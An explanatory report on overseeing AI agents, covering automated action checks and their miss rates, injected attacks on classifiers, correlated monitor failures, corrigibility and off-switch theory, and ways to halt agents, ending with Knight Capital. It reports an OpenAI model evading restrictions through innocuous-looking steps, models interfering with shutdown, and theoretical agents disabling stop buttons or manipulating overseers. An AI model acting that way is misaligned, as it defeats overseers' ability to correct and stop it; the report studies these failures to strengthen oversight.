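OpenAI has built a similar check for its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside the company. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and ran without review. The check examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of these, so only three actions led to a question for the user.

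The check reduced 720 interruptions to three, but that doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. It caught 90.3% of artificial overeager cases. Because dangerous cases are rare in the company's own traffic, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial ones, and nobody knows how closely the 90.3% matches the rate in real use.

### Later evidence on auto mode

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. The comparison was not randomised, relied on a model's grading, and covered only accounts that let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, so an arbitrary threshold is less likely to explain it.

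Another weakness is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose Anthropic's safety system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the comparison. The real flagging rates might just as easily strengthen Anthropic's case, but without them the comparison is inconclusive.

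Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which improved the classifier and then tested the new version on other attacks it had never had access to. In this unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked on directly, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence of general improvement. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen set, the new version would miss about 8% of it.

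In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. This result is less informative about the check, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested requests that were deliberately ambiguous about scope or risk. They found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's and attribute the difference to a different workload.

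Anthropic also cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a refusal, as evidence that the check is "doing real work". False alarms alone could explain this, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one. Somebody would have to examine a sample of the refusals to find out whether they prevented anything.

### Harm that builds up over many actions

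A check that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose a booking agent reserves places in ten gym classes for a member who intends to go to one, then cancels the other nine shortly before they start. The member is entitled to make each booking and cancellation, but nine places may go unused while other people wait for them.

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model sometimes got around restrictions during internal use by taking steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI suspended access to the model, trained it to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions.

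When the monitor finds signs that the agent is evading a user's constraint or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A history with a suspected problem in it is easier to judge than the single command in an approval request, but it takes longer to read.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine if it had not timed out. If OpenAI rated this action as low severity because the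 command failed, the rating reflects luck more than the quality of the monitor.

A monitor also has to recognise trouble before an irreversible action, without knowing how the run will end. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop where agents handled refunds, orders and stock. A supervising model watched recorded runs and could replace one irreversible action in each. The researchers then restored the simulation to that point and let the agent continue from the replacement. They compared the outcome with what happened when the agent continued from its original action, to discount recoveries that would have happened without the replacement.

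On 62 runs that were heading for failure, the two best supervisors raised the success rate by 45.5 and 43.5 percentage points. One of them was a small open-weight model, so a useful supervisor does not have to be the most powerful model available. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the rate by only 30.6 points, but by 45.2 on the same runs when it saw the complete record and knew that the agent had failed. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, after which the agent could still make the original mistake. Only this model, of the four tested both ways, showed a clear gap, but that is enough reason to test a live monitor on live decisions instead of choosing the model that best analyzes failures afterward.

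Each supervisor also intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that would have succeeded. These false alarms did little damage in the simulation, but 71% of the test runs were failing. If only one run in 100 were failing, even the supervisor with one false alarm in 25 would raise about four false alarms for every true one.

### Errors that the agent and the checker share

Automated checks are less useful if they fail on the same actions as the agent. Catalini and colleagues assumed that this happens often but did not estimate how often. The most common miss in auto mode may be an example. An agent that takes "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push has misread the request, and in March the classifier was also a Claude model, probably with similar training. Removing the agent's explanations stops it from passing on its interpretation, but the classifier can reach the same one independently.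 Only a comparison with classifiers from other developers could show how much of the 17% comes from shared training and how much from the difficulty of the cases.

Separating the checker from the agent removes one source of shared error. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, so the agent tends to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. They add that their check should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could submit harmless-looking requests.

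The agent and the checker can also fail together because they read the same text. Many projects contain a file of instructions for Claude, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier reads it too. A line such as "never force-push" therefore guides both, but a line that wrongly describes a shared database as disposable could mislead both.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper about reading the reasoning that models write before they act, recommends several layers of monitoring that "hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes." In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) measured how failures correlate among models that approve payments. Twelve small models from four families each read one of three sources of evidence, with four models per source. When false evidence persuaded models to approve a fraud, only models that read that source made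 the error, regardless of their family.

Three models reading the same forged invoice therefore provide little more protection than one. It is better to give the models different records, such as the invoice and the company's own file on the supplier. On new data, a rule that required approval from at least two models reading different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted approvals was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

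The two-source rule failed against some attacks in the experiment, so Zanolini had to add a conventional program that compares the fields of a payment with the records and whose result persuasive text can't change. The work comes from one researcher and concerns actions that independent records can confirm, such as a gym cancellation, where the booking system shows who holds the place. Independent records can't confirm that an email is tactful, and several models checking it may have nothing better to consult than the same draft.

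### Who sets the checker's rules

A classifier has to apply somebody's idea of what is acceptable. In auto mode, Anthropic writes the instructions for interpreting commands and consent, and supplies default lists of what to trust, block and exempt. Organisations and individual users can change the lists, in ordinary prose. As Anthropic describes the system in October 2026, the rules apply in a fixed order:

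1. A hard rule blocks an action whatever the user says.
2. A soft rule blocks an action unless an exception or the user's explicit instruction permits it.
3. An exception lifts a soft rule that would otherwise apply.
4. An explicit instruction lifts any remaining soft rule, but it has to describe the exact action. "Force-push this branch" is sufficient and "clean up the repo" is not.

Employees can't delete their organisation's rules, but they can add exceptions that can override its soft rules. An organisation that wants a firm limit needs a hard rule, or a permission setting that takes effect before the classifier receives the action. It can also require a person to approve particular commands, even in auto mode. The classifier ignores rule settings stored inside a project, because otherwise downloaded code could include its own exemptions.

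Users can also remove protections by accident when they customise the rules. A new list replaces all the default rules unless the user includes a marker that keeps them, so someone who meant to add one prohibition may discard more than a dozen others.

The defaults change over time. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions that auto mode blocked, because doing so bypasses review by colleagues. By October, auto mode allowed these pushes by default. The change may be reasonable, since many people who work alone routinely push to the main branch. But users who keep the defaults receive such changes through updates, and a team that relied on the old rule may not notice.

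People outside the organisation have no part in writing these rules. Some defaults protect them, such as the rule against changing shared resources or jobs that the agent did not create. But a user can lift every default with an explicit instruction except the one hard rule, which concerns confidential data leaving the organisation. If Bird had written "cancel the booking of whoever is first in the queue", the classifier could have accepted this as permission, although the booking belonged to someone else.

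## Why an agent would ask first or accept being stopped

Permissions, approval gates and automated checks are external controls on an agent. They work better if the agent also asks before taking a doubtful step that no rule covers, and stops when told to. An agent that pursues only its goal has little reason to do either.

### The incentive to avoid interruption

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, and that there is a 20% chance that somebody will stop it first. The task is then worth 8 on average. If the agent can disable the stop by giving up 1, it can expect 9, so it disables the stop. The agent needs only a goal, a prediction that being stopped would keep it from reaching that goal, and an easy way to avoid being stopped. It doesn't need a survival instinct. An approval gate is a milder version of the same obstacle, because asking takes time and the answer may be no.

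An agent would also resist attempts to correct its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises some measure of success, *U*, although its programmers meant to give it a different one. A future in which the agent pursues something else scores poorly on *U*, so the agent has a reason to keep the programmers from changing its goal. This is true even if the agent understands that they made a mistake, because *U* doesn't reward it for doing what they meant.

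These arguments concern an idealised agent that maximises a score, whereas training gives a language model a much less tidy mixture of habits. Still, in some experiments language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They set four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents, so halting on command is not enough if the sub-agents it started keep running.

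*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. By this description, an agent that gets approval with a misleading summary is not corrigible, even if it would have obeyed a refusal.

Writing down a goal that produces this behaviour is difficult. Soares and colleagues tried to do this for a single correction, a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its ordinary task if nobody presses the button and shut down if somebody does. Suppose completing the task is worth 10 to the agent. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

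The obvious repair is to make the two outcomes equally valuable, an approach called utility indifference. Let *U*_N be the value of the ordinary task and *U*_S the value of shutting down properly. The agent receives *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where *a* is the agent's earlier action and

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed; *a*].

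The correction *f* gives the agent the reward it would have expected without the interruption. With this correction, the agent obeys the button and will not give up any reward to influence whether anyone presses it.

Unfortunately, the agent also has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the shutdown command takes any extra effort, the agent leaves the feature out, because *f* offsets the resulting loss.

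The agent can also exploit the compensation. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and *f* gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent now gets 10 however the coin lands, though the odds of heads haven't changed. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do damage whenever things went badly for it, so that people would press the button.

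Penalties for deception do not solve the problem either. The agent would still want to influence its programmers and would look for ways that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, much as an agent given a list of forbidden actions looks for an action the list omits. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements. This failure is more discouraging because they chose the button as the simplest case of correction, not because they expected anyone to install one in a real agent.

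### Interruptions during learning

An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. An operator sometimes has to press a "big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions. If the interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid situations where they happen, or to disable the button.

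Safe interruptibility requires that an agent interrupted during training still learn, in the long run, a way of acting as good as the one it would have learned without interruptions.

Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on its learning rule. For example, a warehouse robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 7. A supervisor stops it on half its trips along the short route, and a stopped trip is worth nothing. Under the Sarsa rule, the robot updates its estimates from what it actually did next, including the forced stops, so it comes to value the short route at 5 and takes the long one. Under Q-learning, it updates from the best action available next, whether or not it took that action, so it still values the short route at 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change.

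This result is real but narrow. It concerns what an agent learns, and an agent that already knows about the button could still plan around it. It also treats the interruption as noise, but if the supervisor stopped the robot because people were walking along the short route, we would want the robot to learn from that.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's decision to stop an agent as evidence about what the person wants. The agent tries to maximise value for the person but doesn't know exactly what the person values. It is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once without asking the person, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

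If the agent acts at once, it expects E[*U*]. If it waits for a rational person who knows *U*, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so it expects E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action could turn out either way.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person blocks the bad case. Asking therefore gains 5, even though the agent was 90% sure that the action was good.

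The result holds only if the person's answer depends on *U*. If the person stopped half of all actions at random, asking would be worth 2, half as much as acting, and the agent would do better to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random stop to lightning, which gives the agent no information about whether it was doing the right thing.

A designer can make an agent doubt itself too much. If the agent in the example wrongly believed that half of its actions were bad, it would expect to lose 20 by acting and would ask every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. Frequent needless questions also make human reviewers less attentive.

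An agent may not learn enough from watching people to stop needing to ask what they want. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), an agent that infers goals from behaviour can learn only so much when the same action suits more than one goal. Suppose a gym member either wants Monday's class in particular or is equally happy with Monday's or Tuesday's, and the agent thinks both equally likely. The member books Monday. A member who wanted Monday in particular was certain to do this, while one who was happy with either day had a 50% chance of doing so, and the agent's confidence that the member wants Monday in particular therefore rises only to two thirds. The agent is still unsure even though the member chose perfectly rationally, and it could settle the matter by asking.

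### When the person makes mistakes

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person in the example refuses bad actions at that rate and approves every good one, asking is worth

9 − 0.864 × 5 = 4.68,

and the gain falls from 5 to 0.68. The basic game makes asking free. Once asking costs the agent more than 0.68 in delay or lost work, it has a reason to act alone, even though it wants only what is good for the person.

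The expected gain from asking is the probability of harm times its size times the catch rate (0.1 × 50 × 0.136 = 0.68), which is the same as the expected gain from a review when the harm is irreversible. An agent that shares the person's aims therefore has a reason to ask in the same cases in which a designer has a reason to review. But if the person refuses more than about 7.6% of the good actions, the agent does better to act alone, even when asking has no other drawback. With a reviewer who caught 89% of bad actions and approved all the good ones, the gain would be 4.45. Tired reviewers therefore miss harmful actions and also weaken the agent's reason to submit actions for review.

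Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. That reasoning is sound for a toddler, but an overconfident agent would apply it to its user too.

They model less extreme mistakes by assuming that the person approves an action with probability

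1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where a higher *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* at 10, the person in the example approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one less than 1% of the time, and asking gains 2.5. With *β* at 50, the rates are 55% and 27%, and asking loses 0.4. If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

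*σ*² × (average responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (probability of correction).

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as *U* rises, and a correction is any decision that overrules the agent's best guess. An agent has more reason to ask first when it is unsure and when the person can tell good actions from bad ones. A confident agent expects most corrections to make the outcome worse.

This formula assumes that serious mistakes are rare, because the chance that a person approves an action falls steeply as its harm grows. But the testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the agent's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on only five statistics, which a designer could in principle estimate from real reviewers instead of assuming a convenient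 curve.

Even a perfectly rational person who can answer without effort may not protect a third party, because *U* in the game is the value to the person who holds the switch. Andrew Bird objected when his agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class, so asking him would have helped. A user who didn't mind would have said yes, and the stranger would have lost the place even though the agent deferred to its user.

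### When the agent is wrongly certain

An agent that is sure of *U* learns nothing from a refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent defers only to a perfectly rational person, since anyone else might stop it by mistake. An agent that is sure of something false is more troubling. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error produces such an agent.

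His agent chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to everybody, and a bold one, worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. It doesn't know which kind of person it serves. This resembles the off-switch game, and a correctly programmed agent would follow the person's instructions. But in 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error and gives +54 instead of −50. The faulty agent is still uncertain about the person, but it rates the bold action higher for both kinds of person, so no instruction can change its choice.

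In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the person is the kind who loses 50, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. The other 95% of cases bring a gain of at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9 to the average. The person therefore loses on average whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't change this, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it.

Carey then considers a hard-coded stop that works whatever the agent believes. The person can order the safe action and use the stop if the agent does something else. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. The advantage disappears if the agent can avoid the situations in which the stop works. Utility indifference fixes this only if avoiding them would leave the agent slightly worse off. If the agent would gain slightly, for example by using the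 button's hardware for something else, it avoids them and the person loses the advantage again.

Carey argues that making an agent also uncertain about its own programming would be enough for it to accept shutdown only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter and the code representing that uncertainty had no bugs. People need a shutdown button most when an assumption of this kind has failed.

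Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with a cruder example, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it unsure what satisfies them. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it was never unsure whether satisfaction was the right goal.

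Carey's argument matters more for oversight because the off-switch game explains only why a well-made agent would defer, and a deployer also needs protection from badly made agents.

### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) still assumes that the agent's aims are correct, the person is rational, and asking has no penalty. It changes only what each side can observe, and the agent may still do better to act without asking.

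In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows whether it is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

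| System | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to answer without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses, while on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person agrees. Always asking is worth 1 overall.

The agent does better if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. The four outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. The agent bypasses a rational person half the time because old code does little damage when it fails, and asking about it would lose the 3 points on version 1.0.

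The problem arises because the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't. An agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows. In Bird's case, the agent had found out that the server would let it cancel another member's place, while Bird knew how he felt about taking a place from a stranger.

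If the agent tells the person which code it has, the person approves only the two good combinations. Asking is then worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than the 1.75 from partly acting alone. An approval request that describes an action's effect therefore helps the person answer and also gives the agent a better reason to ask.

But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the best policy one in which the agent defers less often. The person's expected result never gets worse under that policy, but less deference is still a loss if the deployer valued deference as protection against an agent with the wrong aims, a possibility this model rules out.

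### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a working agent faces hundreds. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a whole run. At each step, a trained agent, which the designer doesn't retrain, proposes an action, and a control layer chooses whether to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the layer asks and the person oversees, the person's side can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

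The person therefore can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical and to isolate the agent's own reasons for deferring.

Their main theorem is that in such a game, if the agent benefits from the added autonomy of switching from asking to playing at some step, the switch does not make the person worse off. The proof relies on two assumptions.

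One condition is that the game between the agent and the person is a Markov potential game. Each side's total expected reward then splits into a shared part, Φ, and a private part that the side's own choices can't affect. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the gain must come from Φ, so the shared part of the person's reward rises by the same amount.

The person's private part could still fall, since it may depend on what the agent does. The other assumption, the "ask-burden", is that it doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. This assumption wouldn't hold for a reviewer who keeps up a skill by answering questions, or for an official who values being consulted.

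The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both sides the same reward, so whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this and present the assumptions as specifications for a designer to build in. The theorem doesn't show that any existing agent meets them.

They also give a weaker guarantee for rewards that differ slightly. If each side's private reward per step is at most *κ*, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can lower the person's total reward by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With *κ* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.99, that limit is 40. The penalty for a safety violation in one of their simulations is 50, so the guarantee allows even a small difference in aims to do almost as much harm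 over a long run as one violation.

The shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, if any safe way of playing exists, one such way needs the least oversight, and that neither side can reduce the oversight further on its own without giving up safety. Someone still has to list the unsafe actions first.

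In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to give guests access to a house with a smart lock. The agent can safely start the lock's software, search the user's email and extract a list of guests. But the instruction doesn't settle whether the list is right or how long the access should last. If the agent guesses, it may let the wrong people in or give guests access for too long. It should ask about those two points and do the rest by itself.

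Overman and Bayati built 144 such scenarios from an existing collection of tool-use tasks and trained two language models on 114 of them, one to play the agent and one to play the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated person oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

These rates show that two models can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages, but they are not evidence about human overseers, because a language model played the person. The scenarios also guarantee that the next step is safe whenever the agent asks and the person oversees, so the simulated reviewer never examines an action and misses the danger. By contrast, Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people are important future work.

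### How often an agent asks in practice

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code, a widely used agent, stopped to ask users for clarification more often than they interrupted it. The difference grew as tasks got harder, and the agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

People seem to be less involved in complex tasks, where the agent asks more questions. For agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks. These figures come from different products and are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. They still suggest that oversight of difficult work depends more on the agent asking questions.

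Many of those questions have little to do with permission, however. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Another 12% of stops concerned missing passwords or access, without which it presumably couldn't have continued. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action, which is the case the off-switch game describes.

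The study doesn't show that Claude Code weighs the value of asking as the agent in the off-switch game does. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, so it may ask out of habit. A habit has the advantage that, unlike a calculation, it needn't weaken when the user reviews carelessly. But it may fail in situations unlike those in training, and the game doesn't predict when.

Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. A model also classified the reasons for stopping. It would be more useful to know the share of risky steps and the share of safe steps at which the agent asks, both of which Overman and Bayati report for their simulation. Anthropic's study gives neither,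 so the same totals could have come from an agent that asked constantly about file names and never about other people's bookings.

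## Stopping an agent in time and repairing the harm

An agent that should have asked before acting, but didn't, may already be doing damage when somebody notices. People then have to stop it, which can take more than closing a program, and repair what they can.

### What a stop has to reach

Closing an agent's program stops it from making new decisions, but actions it has already arranged may continue. Suppose a shop's agent schedules 500 customer emails for the evening, hands a price update to a second agent and reserves stock with a supplier. If an employee closes the program in the afternoon, the emails still go out, the second agent still changes the prices, and the supplier still holds the stock.

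*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or pass on an agent's authority, including credentials, delegated tasks, queued messages, timers, reservations and operations that another company's system has already accepted. Because of these carriers, three common signs that an agent has been stopped can be misleading. A confirmation of cancellation may mean only that the other system will try to cancel. A program can end while its queued jobs remain. Revoking a credential blocks its further use, but the agent may already have used it to create a second credential or start a job that never checks the first one again.

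Zhu and Wang propose stopping an agent in two steps. First, the system that issues permissions stops issuing any under the agent's original authorisation. Then each outside system the agent can affect refuses further actions under that authorisation. In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still took effect after a cancellation alone or the first step alone, but not after both steps. The test suite has only 17 cases and uses no real outside providers. If an outside system can't show whether it still holds work for the agent, they classify the stop as indeterminate, however much time has passed. This rule is sensible because people who believe an agent has stopped will stop looking for its effects.

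Cutting off everything connected to an agent can stop unrelated work. If another department also uses one of the connected agents, that agent should keep doing the work that department authorised independently, which requires good records. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a shutdown controller that finds related work through records the agents can't alter, and warns that the controller may also interrupt unrelated tasks if those records are incomplete.

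*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, recommends withdrawing open approval requests when someone presses "Stop", because a late click on "Allow" could otherwise set off the action.

### Grades of stop

| Grade | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Holding one action | That action and those that depend on it | The rest of the task |
| Pausing | New steps by the agent | Jobs already queued elsewhere |
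| Withdrawing access | Further use of a tool or account | Jobs that no longer need the credential |
| Shutting down | The agent, its sub-agents and its schedules | Actions that outside systems have already accepted |

Milder interventions do less damage when the alarm is false, so people can use them sooner and on weaker evidence. A full shutdown can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases and deletes each original before it writes the copy, a shutdown between those two steps loses a record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's scope where full termination would cause significant loss. In this case, someone could withdraw the agent's permission to delete and let it continue copying.

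*MI9* (2025), a proposed system for governing running agents, reserves termination for critical violations that milder measures fail to contain. But trying milder measures first takes time, and an agent that is sending payments to the wrong accounts should lose access to the payment system at once. Any restriction must also cover the agent's sub-agents, as *MI9* notes, or the agent could use them to get around it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that there must be a safe way to resume after a stop, in case the stop was unnecessary.

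### Holding one action and what depends on it

To hold a single action, the software needs a record of which other actions depend on it. It can store the task as a graph, with an arrow from each action to every action that needs its result. When a person holds an action, the software follows the arrows from it, holds every action it reaches and lets the other branches continue. *Omni-IO Skills* (2026) describes an agent program that does this when a step fails. If an agent is handling a returned purchase, holding the refund should also hold the email that confirms it, but the agent can still update the stock count.

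Existing software often fails to stop an agent in time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, five of which can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, when an action ran in parallel with an approval step, it took effect while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late. Khan then ran 1,000 random workflows on one framework. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval step ran during the pause, but all 577 that the framework had scheduled in parallel with it did.

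The framework thus respected only the dependencies that had been recorded. If the agent issues the refund and the confirmation email in the same step, with no recorded dependency between them, the software can't detect that the email will be false if someone refuses the refund.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that every consequential action must pass through. It holds only that action, so harmless work such as reading a database continues. It also refuses late actions from a cancelled run. Without it, an action in any of the six frameworks could take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. The program blocked every violation Khan had measured, provided that no action could bypass it. It is less clear how much the flaw matters in everyday use. Live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on a more natural set of customer-service tasks they made their changes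 one at a time, and the flaw did no harm.

### How delay turns into harm

When an agent repeats a harmful action, the total harm depends on how long the stop takes:

harm before the halt = actions per minute × harm per action × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to halt).

Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions a minute, and people need 10 minutes to detect the problem, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to halt the agent. By the time it stops, it has taken 20 × 16 = 320 harmful actions. If each does £5 of harm, the total is £1,600.

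Saving a minute at any of the three stages prevents 20 actions, so it is best to shorten the stage where saving a minute takes the least money or effort. Detection is the longest stage here, and an alarm that cuts it from 10 minutes to 1 reduces the total from 320 actions to 140. An instant pause button would prevent only 20 actions.

A designer can also remove the five minutes spent deciding by having the alarm halt the agent automatically. This prevents 100 harmful actions when the alarm is true and stops useful work when it is false. If 17% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example based on Claude Code's error rates, an automatic halt prevents an average of 17 harmful actions and causes 0.83 needless stops per alarm. It is worthwhile if a needless stop does less damage than about 20 harmful actions. A brief pause may well meet that condition even when a full shutdown would not.

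The formula assumes that the agent acts at a steady rate. If the agent starts other agents and the rate doubles every four minutes, a 16-minute delay allows about 1,730 actions and a 7-minute delay about 270, so the same alarm prevents 84% of the harm instead of the 56% it prevents at a steady rate. In the gym case, a single request did all the harm, so no stop would have been fast enough.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

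Detection isn't always the longest delay. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program that sent orders to stock exchanges malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

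Knight had installed new software, but a technician missed one of eight servers. An old function remained on that server, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order program and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

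Even so, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was spent working out what to do. The technology team looked for the cause while the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same error. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With that guidance, staff could have disconnected the program first and then looked for the cause.

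Knight should also have had controls that worked without a human decision. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required brokers to check orders before they reached the market and block any that were erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no automated control enforced it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

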